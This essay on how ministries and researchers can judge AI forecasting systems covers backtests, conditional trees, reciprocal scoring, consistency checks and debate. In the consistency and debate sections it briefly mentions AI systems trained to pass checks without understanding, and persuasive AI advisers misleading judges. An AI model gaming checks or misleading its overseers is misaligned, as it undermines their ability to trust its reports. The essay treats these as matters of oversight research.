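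More text is available for later cut-offs. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models with cut-offs one year apart, from 2013 to 2024, so that researchers can measure how much leakage improves forecasts. Models whose training data covered the forecast period had a statistically clear advantage at predicting share returns from news headlines. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents similar models and describes their accuracy as a conservative lower bound. If a weak model with no knowledge of the future can forecast civil wars better than the base rate, leakage doesn't explain its success, and a stronger model of the same kind would probably do at least as well. A poor result wouldn't show that a stronger model would fail.

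Old text also cannot supply more rare events. However clean the backtest, the twentieth century had only two world wars.

### Early signs of a distant event

A ministry could also look for events in the next few years that should change its estimate of a distant risk. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of war between two nuclear powers by 2050 at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they will shut down their military hotline for at least 90 days before 2031, and she would raise her estimate to 26% if they did. If they don't, her estimate must fall to 6%, because

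0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%.

In 2031 everyone will know which figure applies. She can then add later events under each branch to build what the Forecasting Research Institute calls a conditional tree.

Some events are much more informative than others. One simple measure is the average squared change in her estimate, which for the hotline question is 0.2 × 0.16² + 0.8 × 0.04² = 0.0064. Learning for certain whether the war would happen would give the maximum, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the hotline question scores about 7% of the maximum. An event that would raise her estimate to 40% but has only a 1% chance of happening scores about 1%.

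McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Conditional Trees* to study whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would shift their views. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, scored 6.3% of the maximum for informativeness. The best of the popular AI questions on two forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

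These figures measure how much eight people expect to change their minds. Nobody knows yet whether they will, or whether they would be right to. The same doubt applies to the adviser's numbers on the hotline, which imply that the two powers would shut it down in 52% of the futures that lead to war and in 16% of the others. Forecasters can soon learn whether the hotline stays open, but checking the 52% would require data from many nuclear wars.

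Early signs are more useful for choosing between two advisers who disagree. Suppose a pessimist gives the hotline a 40% chance of closing and an optimist gives it 10%. If it closes, the evidence favours the pessimist by 4 to 1, and a minister who thought each equally likely to be right should give the pessimist's view a probability of 80%. If it stays open, the evidence favours the optimist by 1.5 to 1. This assumes that the advisers' short-range forecasts follow from their views of the long-range risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend choosing several signs that are closely related to the distant outcome but not to one another, since ten versions of the hotline question would provide little more evidence than one.

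The two sides may disagree about which signs matter. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study thought they would learn most from concrete harms caused by AI, while the experts preferred questions about what AI could do and whether developers had made it safe. The groups were too small to establish a general difference.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

A forecaster who makes a correct prediction about 2050 will wait a long time for her reward, and if she predicted a nuclear war, she may never receive it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser whom a firm will pay only if it survives, which gives the adviser an incentive to say that the firm won't go bankrupt.

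Reciprocal scoring lets organisers pay forecasters straight away. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she believes the other team's members are working hard to find the right answer, the best way to match their median is to look for the right answer herself.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for being close to the outcome, and another for being close to a panel of superforecasters. The third group's prizes did not depend on accuracy. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which covered each person's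 whole range of estimates, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better. The group scored against the superforecasters was trying to match people who probably knew more than they did, so Lehmann doubts that the result shows what would happen between two equal teams.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen good forecasters each estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that the rankings were right. In August 2020, the forecasters' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. A forecaster who had foreseen those numbers would have earned less by reporting them than by repeating what everyone else thought.

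Scoring forecasts by their closeness to superforecasters' estimates would have favored the less accurate forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters there gave AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3% chance. Once the answer was known, a forecaster who said 60% would have had a Brier score of 0.16, and one who said 2.3% would have had 0.95 (lower is better). Scored against the superforecasters' estimate instead, the first would have had 0.33 and the second 0. *Better scoring rules* (Sempere, 2022) compares this method to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by guessing which faces the other judges will prefer.

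People also have a reason to hold back what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two strangers earn money if they give the same label to a photograph. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", since the other person may not know the species. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other team is likely to find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help when an AI system has understood something no human forecaster has. Replacing the human team with other AI systems could make matters worse, since they may share its mistakes.

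In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the best fifth put it at 1.1% and the worst at 32%. The people with low estimates may have understood their opponents' arguments better. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with typical views will look good at predicting others' forecasts.

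Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for scoring answers without outcomes and concluded that policymakers should not use them yet, because the evidence is sparse and most methods are too complicated to explain. In one experiment with a related method, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and they were less truthful than people who received a flat fee.

An untested proposal would tie an AI system's rewards to an eventual outcome through a series of forecasts. For example, in August, developers ask a system what it will forecast in September about a November election. They reward the August answer based on how well it matches the September one, and repeat this each month until the election result determines the last reward. Arun argues in *Recursive forecasting* that even a system trained to care only about quick rewards would then have a reason to be accurate.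 A forecast for 2050 would need 24 yearly steps, and until 2050 the ministry would know only that the system had predicted its own later answers.

### Numbers that cannot all be right

Some forecasts can be shown to be flawed before the outcome is known, because they are inconsistent with each other. Suppose an adviser gives a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold until 2040 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will break before then. Exactly one of these will come true, so the squared differences between her forecasts and the outcomes (1 if true, 0 if false) will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If she had said 50% both times, they would have added up to 0.50, a smaller error whether or not the ceasefire holds.

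Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten rules of this kind and measure how much money a trader could be certain of making from a forecaster who breaks them. One rule is that the chance of two things both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second if the first happens. Here are three invented advisers on a treaty:

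| Adviser | Both sides sign | Both ratify, if they sign | Both sign and ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Adviser A has made a mistake, because 50% of 60% is 30%. Advisers B and C both pass, although they disagree completely about the treaty. An adviser can apply a mistaken theory of diplomacy without contradicting herself.

Consistency was still a useful sign of accuracy among the language models of 2024. Models that broke the rule in the table more often tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions based on news reports. The check for opposites, like the one on the ceasefire, was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested only a few models, and the stronger ones may have been both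 more consistent and more accurate simply because they were more capable overall.

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The same researchers built a program that adjusted a model's answers so that they broke a consistency rule less often, but the forecasts did not reliably improve. Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in 2026 with a second model that read the forecaster's reasoning before reconciling its probabilities. Perhaps it helps to find out why two answers conflict instead of choosing a number between them. If developers train a system to pass these checks, though, passing them becomes weaker evidence that it understands the world.

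A ministry can check an adviser's forecasts for contradictions, however far ahead they look. In 2024, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues published 3,000 such checks for questions due to be resolved by 2028. If an adviser rarely contradicted itself about next year but often did about 2050, the ministry would have good reason to distrust its forecasts for 2050.

### Arguments that others can inspect

An AI adviser can set out its reasoning and give a source for each fact. Officials can then check a random sample of the citations instead of all of them. If one citation in ten were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false citation 96% of the time. But an adviser can cite only true facts and still mislead people by leaving others out. One remedy is to have a second AI system argue the opposite case and point out what is missing.

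Experiments on debate give some support to this idea. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges questions about long stories they had not read. When two people who had read the story argued for different answers and quoted from it, the judges were right 84% of the time. When the judges heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. More skilled debaters made the judges more accurate, but more skilled single advisers made them less accurate. A persuasive adviser can therefore mislead people when nobody argues the other side, and today's AI forecasters usually present their reasons this way.

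Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models raised human judges' accuracy on similar questions from 60% without help to 88%. The judges were also more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues got less clear results that year with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but on other tasks it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

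A debate about a treaty in 2046 is more like those other tasks. Neither side can quote a passage that contains the answer, and both can make arguments that respectable experts accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament rewarded participants for persuading each other about long-range risks, but few changed their minds much. A ministry could at least test how debate affects its own officials by having them forecast short-range questions before and after hearing one. If their forecasts changed but their Brier scores didn't improve, the debates were only persuading them.

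### Experts, ministers and rivals

None of this easily convinces forecasting researchers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, does not treat backtests as conclusive evidence that any bot matches the superforecasters, because so many backtests leak. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend testing systems on events that are as recent as possible, and finally letting them trade on live markets to see whether they profit. Researchers might accept a clean backtest as evidence that a method works and a failed consistency check as a reason to reject a system, but they would probably want real outcomes before relying on a system.

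Most of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how a forecasting method worked, and hardly any asked for its track record. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also think that bare probabilities persuade few people, and that policymakers want an explanation and guidance on what to do. Clear reasons are therefore more likely to convince a minister than a table of backtests, though there is little evidence that they improve long-range judgments. Early signs, such as a hotline going dead, might suit her better, because she can understand why they matter and her staff can tell her when they appear.

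Nobody seems to have tested what would convince a rival state. It would suspect that the system's owner had picked flattering tests or trained the system to argue for the owner's interests, so it would probably believe only results it could reproduce. Luo and colleagues released their 1913 model and its training text, so anyone can repeat their tests. A government is unlikely to release the system that advises it on strategy, because a rival with a copy could find out what advice the minister was about to get.

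Two rivals could more easily agree on a list of early signs and each record one set of forecasts. Each could keep its forecasts private at first by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After the events had resolved, they would share the files and compare scores. Each side would then know that the other hadn't rewritten its forecasts, but not whether the better forecaster of early signs such as hotlines was also right about the war.

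### What cheap forecasts change

A human tournament may cover about a hundred questions a year, while an AI system can answer thousands in a day, which makes several of these methods much more practical. A ministry could check whether an adviser's probabilities across a whole region are consistent with one another, or test hundreds of possible early signs to find the few worth watching. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews for their trees, and suggest that language models could do some of this work. AI systems can also build large records on frequent events such as troop movements, ceasefires and sanctions.

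Systems that write questions automatically tend to avoid rare events. Bosse and colleagues told the model that screened their questions to favour those on which good forecasters might reasonably disagree, and to mark down any whose answer was almost certain. This is a sensible way to compare forecasters quickly, but it would exclude a question about whether a nuclear war will start next month.

Large numbers of questions can also create false confidence when one event affects all of them. Suppose 10,000 questions each have an 80% chance of resolving "yes" if one party wins an election and a 20% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes that the first party will win says 80%, and gets about 0.16 if it does and 0.52 if it doesn't. The gambler is worse on average, at 0.34, but will look better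 half the time, and with 10,000 questions the lead will seem beyond doubt. Paleka, Goel and colleagues advise testing forecasters over several separate periods, which takes years for elections and could take centuries for great wars.

If one adviser gives a war a 5% chance and another gives it 1%, the outbreak of that war is evidence for the first adviser over the second by a ratio of 5 to 1. The number of other questions they answered that year doesn't change that ratio.
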